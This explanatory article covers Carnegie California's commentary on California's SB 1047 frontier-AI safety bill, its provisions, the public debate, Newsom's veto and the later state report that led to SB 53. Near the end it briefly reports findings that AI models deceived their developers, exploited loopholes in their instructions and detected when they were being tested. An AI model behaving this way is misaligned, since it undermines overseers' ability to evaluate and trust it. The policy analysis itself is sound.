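# Carnegie's commentary on California's SB 1047 and its veto

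## What was SB 1047, and what did Carnegie publish about it?

SB 1047 (the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and publish safety plans, test whether the models could cause catastrophes, keep the ability to shut them down, and hire outside auditors. Many companies had already promised to test their models before release, but no law required them to.

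Carnegie California, the West Coast office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington, produced three items on the bill that year:

- 11 September: Scott Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), an explainer of the bill and of the arguments over it. Kohler is a nonresident scholar at Carnegie California, and the piece came out two days after the bill reached the governor.
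- 12 September: *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024), an hour-long online debate on whether the bill in its current form would "do more good than harm". The four debaters, two on each side, were Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, Ion Stoica of the University of California at Berkeley, and Lauren Wagner, an adviser to the Data & Trust Alliance.
- 8 October: Kohler and Ian Klaus's *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024), four lessons for future legislation, nine days after the veto. Klaus is Carnegie California's founding director.

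Carnegie, a foreign-policy institute, had reasons to care about a state bill. Kohler and Klaus note that California is home to most of the world's leading AI firms, that its rules on carbon emissions and digital privacy have long influenced the rest of the country, and that leaders around the world followed Newsom's decision. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and Kohler describes states filling the gap. More than a dozen had adopted comprehensive privacy laws since 2018, Utah required generative AI systems to disclose that they were synthetic, and Colorado had legislated against algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 would have regulated how companies build AI systems, while the Utah and Colorado AI laws dealt with what those systems produce.

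All three items carry a notice that Carnegie "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues". The opinions in them belong to Kohler, Klaus and the debaters, and Carnegie itself has no position on SB 1047.

### Which models, and which harms

The version that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied only to "covered models." These were models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, based on the developer's reasonable estimate of average cloud prices at the start of training. Kohler traces the 10^26 threshold to President Biden's executive order on AI.

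Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on additional data. Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model, with a new responsible developer, only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, part of the state's executive branch, was to update both compute thresholds every year. It could not change the dollar minimums, which were adjusted only for inflation. So no regulator could have extended the bill to a model that cost $20 million to train from scratch, however capable.

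Several of the duties also applied to a covered model's "derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies with changes other than fine-tuning (such as access to new tools), and copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but did not exceed the compute threshold.

The bill aimed at catastrophes, under the name of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
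- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

A harm counted only if the model caused or "materially enabled" it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from combining the model with other software if the model contributed nothing material.

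### What a developer had to do

The bill required developers to do much of the work before training began, starting with securing the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, with defences that matched the risk. The text mentions "advanced persistent threats", skilled and well-resourced attackers who break into a network and stay there.

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, which was central to the bill. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had complied. The bill did not prescribe any particular test. Senior staff were responsible for compliance, and the developer had to review the protocol every year and publish it. The developer could redact the published version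 only as needed to protect public safety or trade secrets or to comply with confidentiality law, and the attorney general could ask for the full version.

The last major requirement before training was a "full shutdown" capability, meaning the developer had to be able to promptly stop the training run, the model and all its derivatives, so far as it controlled them. Kohler summarises this as an ability to shut down "in the face of a critical harm", which is a little narrower than the enrolled bill, because the bill didn't specify what should trigger a shutdown. It left developers to set their own conditions in the protocol, and required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

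A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it, even internally, for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards and to ensure that actions taken by the model could be traced to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

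Reasonable care is a standard from tort law, which lets victims of wrongful harm sue for compensation. It requires people to act as a prudent person would in the same position, but not to guarantee that no harm will result. The bill listed considerations for judging reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. The last consideration would have made industry practice part of the legal test, so a company could have fallen short partly because its rivals had become more careful.

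Under the bill, the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general within 30 days of the model being put into use, and every year after that. From 1 January 2026, an outside auditor also had to check each year whether the developer had met its duties under the bill. The auditor would see unredacted documents, and the developer would publish a redacted report. The developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. An incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it works), a critical failure of its controls, or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested.

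### Cloud providers, employees and the state

The bill also set rules for companies that run large computing clusters, which it defined by network speed and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to record the customer's identity and how it paid, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off.

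The bill barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to take concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and from retaliating against those who did. This protection applied to warnings about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including models too small for the rest of the bill to cover, even if the employer had broken no law. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it monthly updates.

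A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed two more. The bill also called for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, preferably within the University of California. It didn't fund the cluster, and even the planning depended on money in a later budget.

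The attorney general would have been the bill's main enforcer, with the power to sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. Developers would have faced civil penalties only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations.

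### An example

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model above the compute threshold, and a start-up then spends $3 million fine-tuning a copy of it. The company is the developer of a covered model and must meet all the requirements described above. If it violates the bill and someone is hurt as a result, it faces a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation and up to $45 million for any later one, in addition to any damages.

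The start-up has no developer duties under SB 1047 because its $3 million in spending is below the $10 million threshold, regardless of how many operations it uses. Ordinary tort law still applies to it.

It is harder to say who is responsible if the start-up's version turns out to be dangerous. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that responsibility would "rest on the original model", which is roughly right but too simple. The company's protocol had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including whether someone could use the model to make a dangerous version. If a few million dollars of fine-tuning could remove the safeguards and leave a model capable of helping people build weapons, the company should have checked for that before release. But it was not liable for everything the start-up did. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*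 discusses a bad actor who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. In that case, the original developer has not materially enabled the harm, and the bill would not hold it liable.

The company also would not need a way to shut down a copy that the start-up had downloaded and was running on its own machines, because full shutdown covered only what the developer controlled. It is less clear whether the company would need a way to shut down the fine-tuned copy if it hosted that copy itself. The clause on fine-tuned derivatives mentions only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading the cheaper version might not be a derivative.

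### From February to August

The bill originally introduced on 7 February required developers to make safety determinations before training and created a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology to oversee them, according to DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), a law firm's summary. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the version of 20 March, which covered any model above 10^26 operations, or with similar performance, and had no dollar floor. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, and certify the answer to the new division under penalty of perjury. Developers who could exclude that possibility avoided many of the other duties.

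In June, a California State Assembly committee analysis, *SB 1047*, proposed removing that exemption, by then called a "limited duty exemption", and adding third-party audits from 2028, a date later changed to 2026. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, a mid-2024 version of the bill replaced the exemption with a requirement for "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Kohler attributes the phrase "reasonable assurance" to the "original draft", but the March version still had the older test.

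The largest changes to the bill came in August. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed the perjury penalty and added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning. They also dropped the Frontier Model Division, moved its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency, and expanded the board overseeing those tasks from five members to nine. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training and only had to record them before deployment. Calvin's overview presents the changes as answers to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Some advocates thought the changes watered down the bill.

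The August text also narrowed what the state could do before anyone came to harm. In the Judiciary Committee's account of the March version, the attorney general could obtain damages or a shutdown order only if there was harm or an imminent risk, but the analysis mentions no such condition for fines. The August text applied that condition to fines too. A company that skipped its testing therefore couldn't have been fined if there was no harm or imminent threat, though the attorney general could still have asked a court to order compliance. Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so this power would have been hard to use.

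The Senate had first passed the bill on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1. Published counts of the August votes disagree. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists the members by name, records a vote of 48 to 16 in favour on 28 August. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to the legislative history on FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site. Wiener's press releases, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give 49–15 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate, while Fortune (2024) reported 41–9 in the Assembly. These last three counts may be early tallies. The bill went to Newsom on 9 September.

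## How did Carnegie present the fight over the bill?

Kohler's explainer came out on 11 September, before Newsom had taken a position. Kohler closed with the questions that he thought divided the two sides: whether frontier models could cause a catastrophe, whether the federal government would act in time if they could, and whether it would be better to regulate something else, such as misuse. He also saw an underlying question, rarely asked aloud, of whether society might choose to "self-insure", meaning that it would carry the risk of catastrophe itself in return for the benefits of AI.

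The coalitions for and against the bill were unusual. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while their competitor Anthropic cautiously favoured it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, codirector of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, opposed it. The Democratic-controlled legislature passed the bill, but some of California's best-known Democrats in Congress wanted it stopped.

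### Could frontier models cause a catastrophe?

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts pointed to serious misuse of AI, perhaps within one to three years. The letter, signed by chief executive Dario Amodei, included no test results, so readers could not check the claim from the letter itself.

In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that no standard test could confirm that a model was able to cause a critical harm. She saw little evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Li also complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. According to Kohler, Wiener answered that other bills dealt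 with many of those problems.

An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which backed the bill, partly supports Lofgren. The committee's staff estimated in June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing that would make them covered models, and thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. The bill was therefore aimed at dangers that nobody had yet observed. The staff accepted this and quoted a think tank's warning that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm.

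Anthropic agreed with Lofgren that methods for reducing the risk were still research problems. Because nobody yet knew the best practices, it wanted a law that made companies adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, without dictating the plan's contents. It thought detailed rules might make sense in two or three years. The two disagreed mainly about whether the law could hold a company to a standard of care before researchers had agreed on how to measure the danger.

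### Would Congress act in time?

OpenAI wanted to leave the matter to the federal government. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to manage them. It also argued that states would compete with those agencies for a small pool of specialists, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. OpenAI cited three bills in Congress as signs of federal progress. It said these would back the new US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and support AI education, but nothing in its description would have required developers to test their models.

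Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His claim was nearly true, but OpenAI's complaint was mainly about who should regulate.

Some members of Congress agreed with OpenAI. Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Newsom against the bill on 15 August. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that they still opposed the bill. They pointed out that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override, but said AI would need international agreements that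 only the federal government could negotiate.

The bill's supporters disagreed with OpenAI and Lofgren largely about what Congress would do. They mostly did not claim that a state law was better in principle. Bengio preferred federal regulation but thought Congress was gridlocked. Anthropic doubted that Congress would act soon enough, and suggested that California could borrow guidance from federal experts in the meantime. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own.

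The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, told Wiener that the bill would unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce and that developers could avoid it by leaving California. The second objection weakens the first, since a law that companies can easily escape is less of a burden.

### Would it be better to regulate misuse?

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that federal law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks, so lawmakers should punish bad conduct and leave the technology alone. It believed American technology companies had succeeded because they could develop products freely and faced regulation only when they sold them. Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, objected in *Blenders Versus Bombs* to making the builders of large models liable for what other people did with them.

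Lofgren and Eshoo instead proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. They added that a California law could not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model online. Their proposal is a serious answer to the threat of biological weapons, but it does little about cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, replied to this argument at a town hall covered in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Kagan said that one more law against mass murder would not deter a terrorist group planning it, and that by the time of a prosecution "the train has already left the station". *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an op-ed replying to Li, compares AI with medicines, aircraft and food, where companies do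 not get to "grade their own homework". Anthropic argued that companies would have a reason to write good safety plans if courts weighed the quality of those plans when deciding liability.

Much of the dispute was about which developers would bear this responsibility. Li warned that "budding coders" could not predict every use of their models. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the bill. Both were wrong about the bill's reach. Even before the August amendments, a person who modified someone else's model became its developer only by fine-tuning it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Andreessen Horowitz counted "at least three" existing models trained with more than that in total, and the three it named came from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The firm was more justified in saying that the $100 million threshold did not exclude every start-up,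 because several of the companies it funded had raised more than that to train models.

### Would the shutdown duty have killed open models?

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change it, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Li (2024), writing in Fortune on 6 August, feared that the bill would discourage people from using such models at all. She described the full shutdown requirement as a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold. She argued that programmers would write less code and collaborate less if they worried that someone might delete the model they were building on. Universities would suffer most, in her view, because their students and researchers depend on models that they cannot afford to train. Lofgren extended the argument to business, saying that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system if its developer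 "could pull the plug at any time".

Supporters said that Li had misread the bill. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told her that the duty did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Bengio wrote that legislators had included this exception so that open developers could comply.

The bill's text when Li wrote was less clear than either side suggested. It defined a full shutdown as stopping three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, which implied that a downloaded copy was exempt because the developer no longer controlled it. But the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so a cautious lawyer could have read "a covered model" to include a model that was already public. Brookings' *Misrepresentations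 of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which is otherwise hard on the bill's opponents, calls this point ambiguous. In June, the Assembly committee's staff had assured open-source users that they could "rest easy", in the same document that set out the faulty definition.

Legislators fixed the wording later in August, so that the duty covered only "a covered model controlled by a developer". Li's reading was defensible when she published it but out of date by the time Kohler summarised it in September. Kohler mentions that amendments had limited key requirements to models under the developer's control, but he presents this as part of Wiener's case and does not say that the final change came after Li's article.

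The amendment did not help start-ups that used a model on the developer's own servers, but they had always depended on the developer's willingness to keep it running. A court-ordered shutdown, which Andreessen Horowitz also feared, would have been a new risk.

The greater burden on open models came from the duty of reasonable care. Before releasing a model, a developer had to consider what other people might turn it into. Brookings notes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that publishing a dangerous model with safeguards so easy to remove was careless. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, still expected the bill to be a significant burden after the changes, because companies cannot track what others do to code they have released.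 Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would concentrate AI further in a few large companies and make it less safe.

Bengio conceded that complying with the bill would take real work for developers of open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He wrote that it would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise", and he thought that was right because nobody can undo a release. Kohler quotes the box-checking phrase but uses it to describe the inadequacy of terms of service, leaving out Bengio's concession.

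### Would society rather bear the risk?

The prominent opponents said that the risk was unproven or that the bill would barely reduce it, and none argued that progress was worth a catastrophe. They then turned to the bill's drawbacks. Andreessen Horowitz warned that Chinese companies were catching up. Lofgren noted that Meta had withheld an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there, and feared the same would happen in California. Local News Matters quotes Meta's prediction that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California at a time where we should be promoting it".

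Lofgren came closest to accepting Kohler's bargain openly. She acknowledged that the dangers of open models might one day justify precautions, but cited a federal report that recommended monitoring those models rather than restricting them for now. This policy is reasonable if warning signs appear before serious harm and governments can still act on those signs once a model is public. Bengio doubted that governments could. He also wrote that people should decide the balance of risk and benefit democratically, rather than leave it to the whims of whichever company was "most reckless or overconfident".

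Anthropic gave the amended bill what Kohler fairly calls "measured support". It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain, and it did not ask Newsom to sign. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that the state might handle audits badly. It also blamed the bill's backers for paying too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process.

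### Those who thought the bill too weak

Kohler's four questions separate supporters from opponents. He gives only a few lines to people who wanted a tougher law, on their complaint that amendments had "watered down" the bill. Some advocates had asked for much more, and Wiener said at the town hall that he had rejected proposals to make companies obtain a licence before training large models.

The complaint has substance. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March version barred developers that could not rule out hazardous capabilities from even starting training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The final bill applied that prohibition to use and release instead. Brookings judged that later limits on lawsuits before any harm occurred, which Anthropic had requested, significantly weakened the bill's protections. But Brookings overstated those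 limits when it said the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened, because the bill still included the power to seek court orders, which worried Anthropic.

### The debate of 12 September

The day after Kohler's explainer, Carnegie California held its two-against-two debate on whether the bill would "do more good than harm". Klaus and Jon Bateman, co-director of Carnegie's technology programme, both took part. Carnegie did not list which side each debater took, and its event page shows an error message in place of a video.

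Two of the debaters had already taken public positions. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. Stoica was the first of 228 signatories of an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto. Ramakrishnan teaches tort law, the source of the bill's reasonable care standard, and Wagner had worked at Meta and Google, but their backgrounds do not show which side they took. Carnegie's biographies mention the companies that Stoica co-founded, including Databricks, but not the link between Hendrycks's organisation and the bill.

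### What Kohler left out

Kohler gives each side's reasons in terms its members would recognise, and he reports opposition from the public sector and civil society as well as industry. But he says little about how the two sides organised. He does not mention the three groups that sponsored the bill, or name Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which both campaigned against it.

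Fortune (2024) reported in July that Wiener had published a letter accusing both firms of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". More than 130 start-up founders joined Y Combinator in a letter warning that the bill could "kill California tech". According to Brookings, Y Combinator also promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But the bill's perjury clause, which legislators later removed, applied only to people who knowingly lied.

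The investors' arguments also appeared elsewhere. The letter that Stoica signed shares a sentence almost word for word with Andreessen Horowitz's open letter, including the phrase "a downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion". Kohler notes that Li was reportedly developing a start-up. The journalist Garrison Lovely adds, in *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy*, that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in it and that Pelosi and the House Democrats cited Li's op-ed. These links don't make Li's argument wrong, but they suggest that the opposition was more connected than a reader of Kohler would suppose.

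Kohler also omits some agreement between the two camps. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and welcomed the new public reporting requirements. The Markup (2024) found that the large technology companies said little about whistleblowers, even in their long letters of opposition. Anthropic, on the other side, thought the whistleblower protections were too broad.

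## Why did Newsom veto the bill, and how did Carnegie scholars respond to his reasons?

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 with a short message to the state Senate. His main objection was that SB 1047 selected models for regulation by their size and cost, which he thought were poor indicators of danger. He rejected two of the opponents' arguments: that there was no problem to solve, and that states had no role in national security. He did not mention open models or the shutdown duty, though much of the public debate had been about them.

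### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to regulate models by the cost and amount of computing used to build them or by their actual risks. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, but he named no such model.

The bill did not separate size from risk as sharply as Newsom did in his veto message. Size mainly determined which developers had to assess their models' actual risks. But some duties, such as the protocol and the yearly audit, applied to every covered model, even one that proved harmless, and almost none of the bill's requirements applied to a dangerous model below the threshold.

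Newsom based his best-known objection on this gap, arguing that the bill could give people "a false sense of security" about how well the state controlled AI. People might relax because a law existed, while the danger came from models it didn't cover. That is possible, but the usual way to fix a law that covers too little is to widen it, and the veto left all of the models uncovered.

Newsom also thought the bill covered too much. It applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and he complained that it set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system. That complaint is partly misleading, because a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no developer duties. But the model's developer would have had those duties whether its customers were shops or power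 stations.

Newsom's last objection was about evidence. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. He praised the US AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national-security risks, and his own agencies, which were studying threats to California's infrastructure. He also noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI.

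Newsom made two large concessions in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" to act, and said safety protocols and proactive guardrails were necessary. He also accepted that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. These concessions are hard to reconcile with a strict demand for evidence. Even the bill's supporters admitted that nobody had yet observed the harms it aimed to prevent, and Newsom did not say how much evidence short of a catastrophe would be enough.

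### Replies to the veto

GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* reported that Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". According to Legal Dive, he also said that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and he blamed the paralysis of Congress. He told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make it easier for them. These replies address the demand for evidence better than the objection about size, because knowing that people already want to do harm does not help a legislator decide which models to regulate.

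In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the idea of regulating AI according to how it is used. He argued that the state would let companies develop systems unsafely and then tell people what they could do with them, "with no way to enforce that on users".

Newsom later gave a more favourable account. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he recalled convening a group of leading experts in 2024, receiving their report in June 2025, and then signing a law that built on their recommendations. That law was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. By this account, the veto gave the state time to study the problem and led to a law that he and Wiener could both support. The veto also meant a delay, because SB 53 took effect only in 2026. Newsom has an obvious interest in this version of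 events, but the sequence he describes is accurate.

### What Kohler and Klaus left out

Kohler and Klaus reported in their October article that Newsom supported the bill's safety aims but concluded that "a different approach was needed". They added that he did not deny in his message that the bill was a serious attempt at mandatory governance of the most powerful upcoming systems.

Kohler and Klaus did not discuss Newsom's reasons for wanting a different approach, including smaller models, the false sense of security, and the choice between regulating by size and by use. They answered arguments that opponents had made before the veto, especially about innovation and liability. Most of their advice would apply to a law with any threshold, which may be why they did not address his reasons. But a legislator trying to write a bill Newsom would sign could not have learned from their article whether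 to keep the 10^26 test.

They also mentioned that the governor had announced a "new effort to craft guardrails", but not that Carnegie's president would help to lead it.

### From commentary to state policy

In September 2024, Newsom asked three people to prepare a report on how California should govern generative AI. They were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had campaigned against SB 1047. Their group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in its final form on 17 June.

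The report's two lead writers were Scott Singer, a Carnegie fellow, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. Klaus was in the writing and editing group, and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor and nonresident Carnegie scholar, was a senior adviser. According to a notice in the report, the scholars who helped the three leaders acted "in their own, independent capacity", and the report does not represent their institutions' positions. Carnegie therefore still had no position on frontier AI law, but several of its scholars were now advising the governor on it. The draft's outside reviewers included people from both sides of the SB 1047 dispute, such as Bengio, who had supported the bill, and Stoica, who had signed the letter against it.

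Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) later wrote *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a Carnegie article explaining SB 53, and a note discloses that the law drew on a report Singer had helped to write. In November 2026, Singer led a second report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), on how to put the law into practice, with Klaus, Kohler and Cuéllar among its writers. It lists Cuéllar as "now at Anthropic", one of the companies that SB 53 was written to regulate, and states that he did the work while at Carnegie. He was Carnegie's president until 2026, so he moved after the California report came out. Another member of the writing group, Michael Chen, has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under SB 53.

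### What had changed since the veto

In a section on what had happened since the veto, Bommasani and colleagues supplied much of the evidence that Newsom had said was missing. They did not argue for or against any bill.

Some of the changes were technical. Developers had learned to improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power while it worked on a problem, which is called inference scaling. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 used it to reason in several steps. Building a model of a given quality also took less computing than before. Both changes weakened the link between the size of a training run and the abilities of the finished model. Companies were also selling agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's Operator, for example, could book reservations and order groceries.

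Other changes concerned danger, and here the report relied heavily on what companies had published about their own models:

- OpenAI rated its risk level as medium for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and model autonomy in February 2025. In April it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.
- Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction.
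- Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks.

The report added that o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, and that researchers had found more signs of models deceiving their developers or exploiting loopholes in their instructions. Some models could often detect when they were being tested, so tests might not show how they would behave in the real world.

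This showed that developers now took seriously some of the dangers that opponents of SB 1047 had called speculative, although it did not show that a model had caused a catastrophe. It also showed how much the state depended on companies' willingness to publish their findings.

### What should count as evidence?

Newsom had asked for rules "based on empirical evidence and science". The California report accepted that standard but counted historical comparisons, computer simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as evidence alongside observed harm. This definition allowed for evidence of harms that had not yet happened. The report gave the example of a nuclear weapon, which nobody needs to watch explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

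They gave a practical reason for this, taken from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a survey led by Bengio. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but those who wait for stronger proof may be unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities. The California report calls this an "evidence dilemma". It favoured laws that produce evidence, for instance by making companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents, because such laws are useful even if the danger turns out to be small.

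The historical comparisons are less convincing. The report drew on the tobacco and oil industries, whose companies misrepresented what they knew about their products' harms, but said it did not mean to suggest that AI companies had the same motives. Some commenters on the draft still objected that AI companies were more open than those industries had been. Others objected that the cases were mostly policy successes and left out failures. The second objection is serious, because cases in which regulation worked cannot show how often early regulation goes wrong.

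The broad definition nevertheless removes one of Newsom's grounds for the veto. If tests, forecasts and reasoning count as evidence, a legislature can act on a danger nobody has yet seen. The report did not settle how strong such evidence must be before the state imposes costly duties. It advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 1047 had similarly excluded harm from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

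### How should a law choose its models?

Carnegie scholars responded most fully to Newsom's main objection in the report's chapter on thresholds. The chapter defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity, such as the number of operations used in training, with a fixed value. It then sets out four things a law could measure.

| What the law measures | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
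| The developer | Number of employees | Small companies can build influential models, while large ones may only be trying out AI |
| The cost of the model | Operations used in training | It predicts risk poorly, and better methods soon make the number out of date |
| The model's abilities | Score on a test of finding software flaws | The result comes only after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust |
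| The model's impact | Number of business users | The figure comes only after release, and developers of open models may not know it |

Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting from the purpose of the law. A law against misuse should be based on a model's dangerous abilities, and a law against large-scale disruption should be based on how widely people use it. In principle this supports Newsom, since neither purpose has much to do with the size of the training run.

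His preference is hard to put into practice because a developer can estimate how much computing a model will use before training starts, but cannot know how dangerous the model is until it exists. Many of SB 1047's duties applied before training, so the bill had to use a measure available by then. There are also fairly well-established ways to measure computing, and the companies that run the data centres may be able to check the figures.

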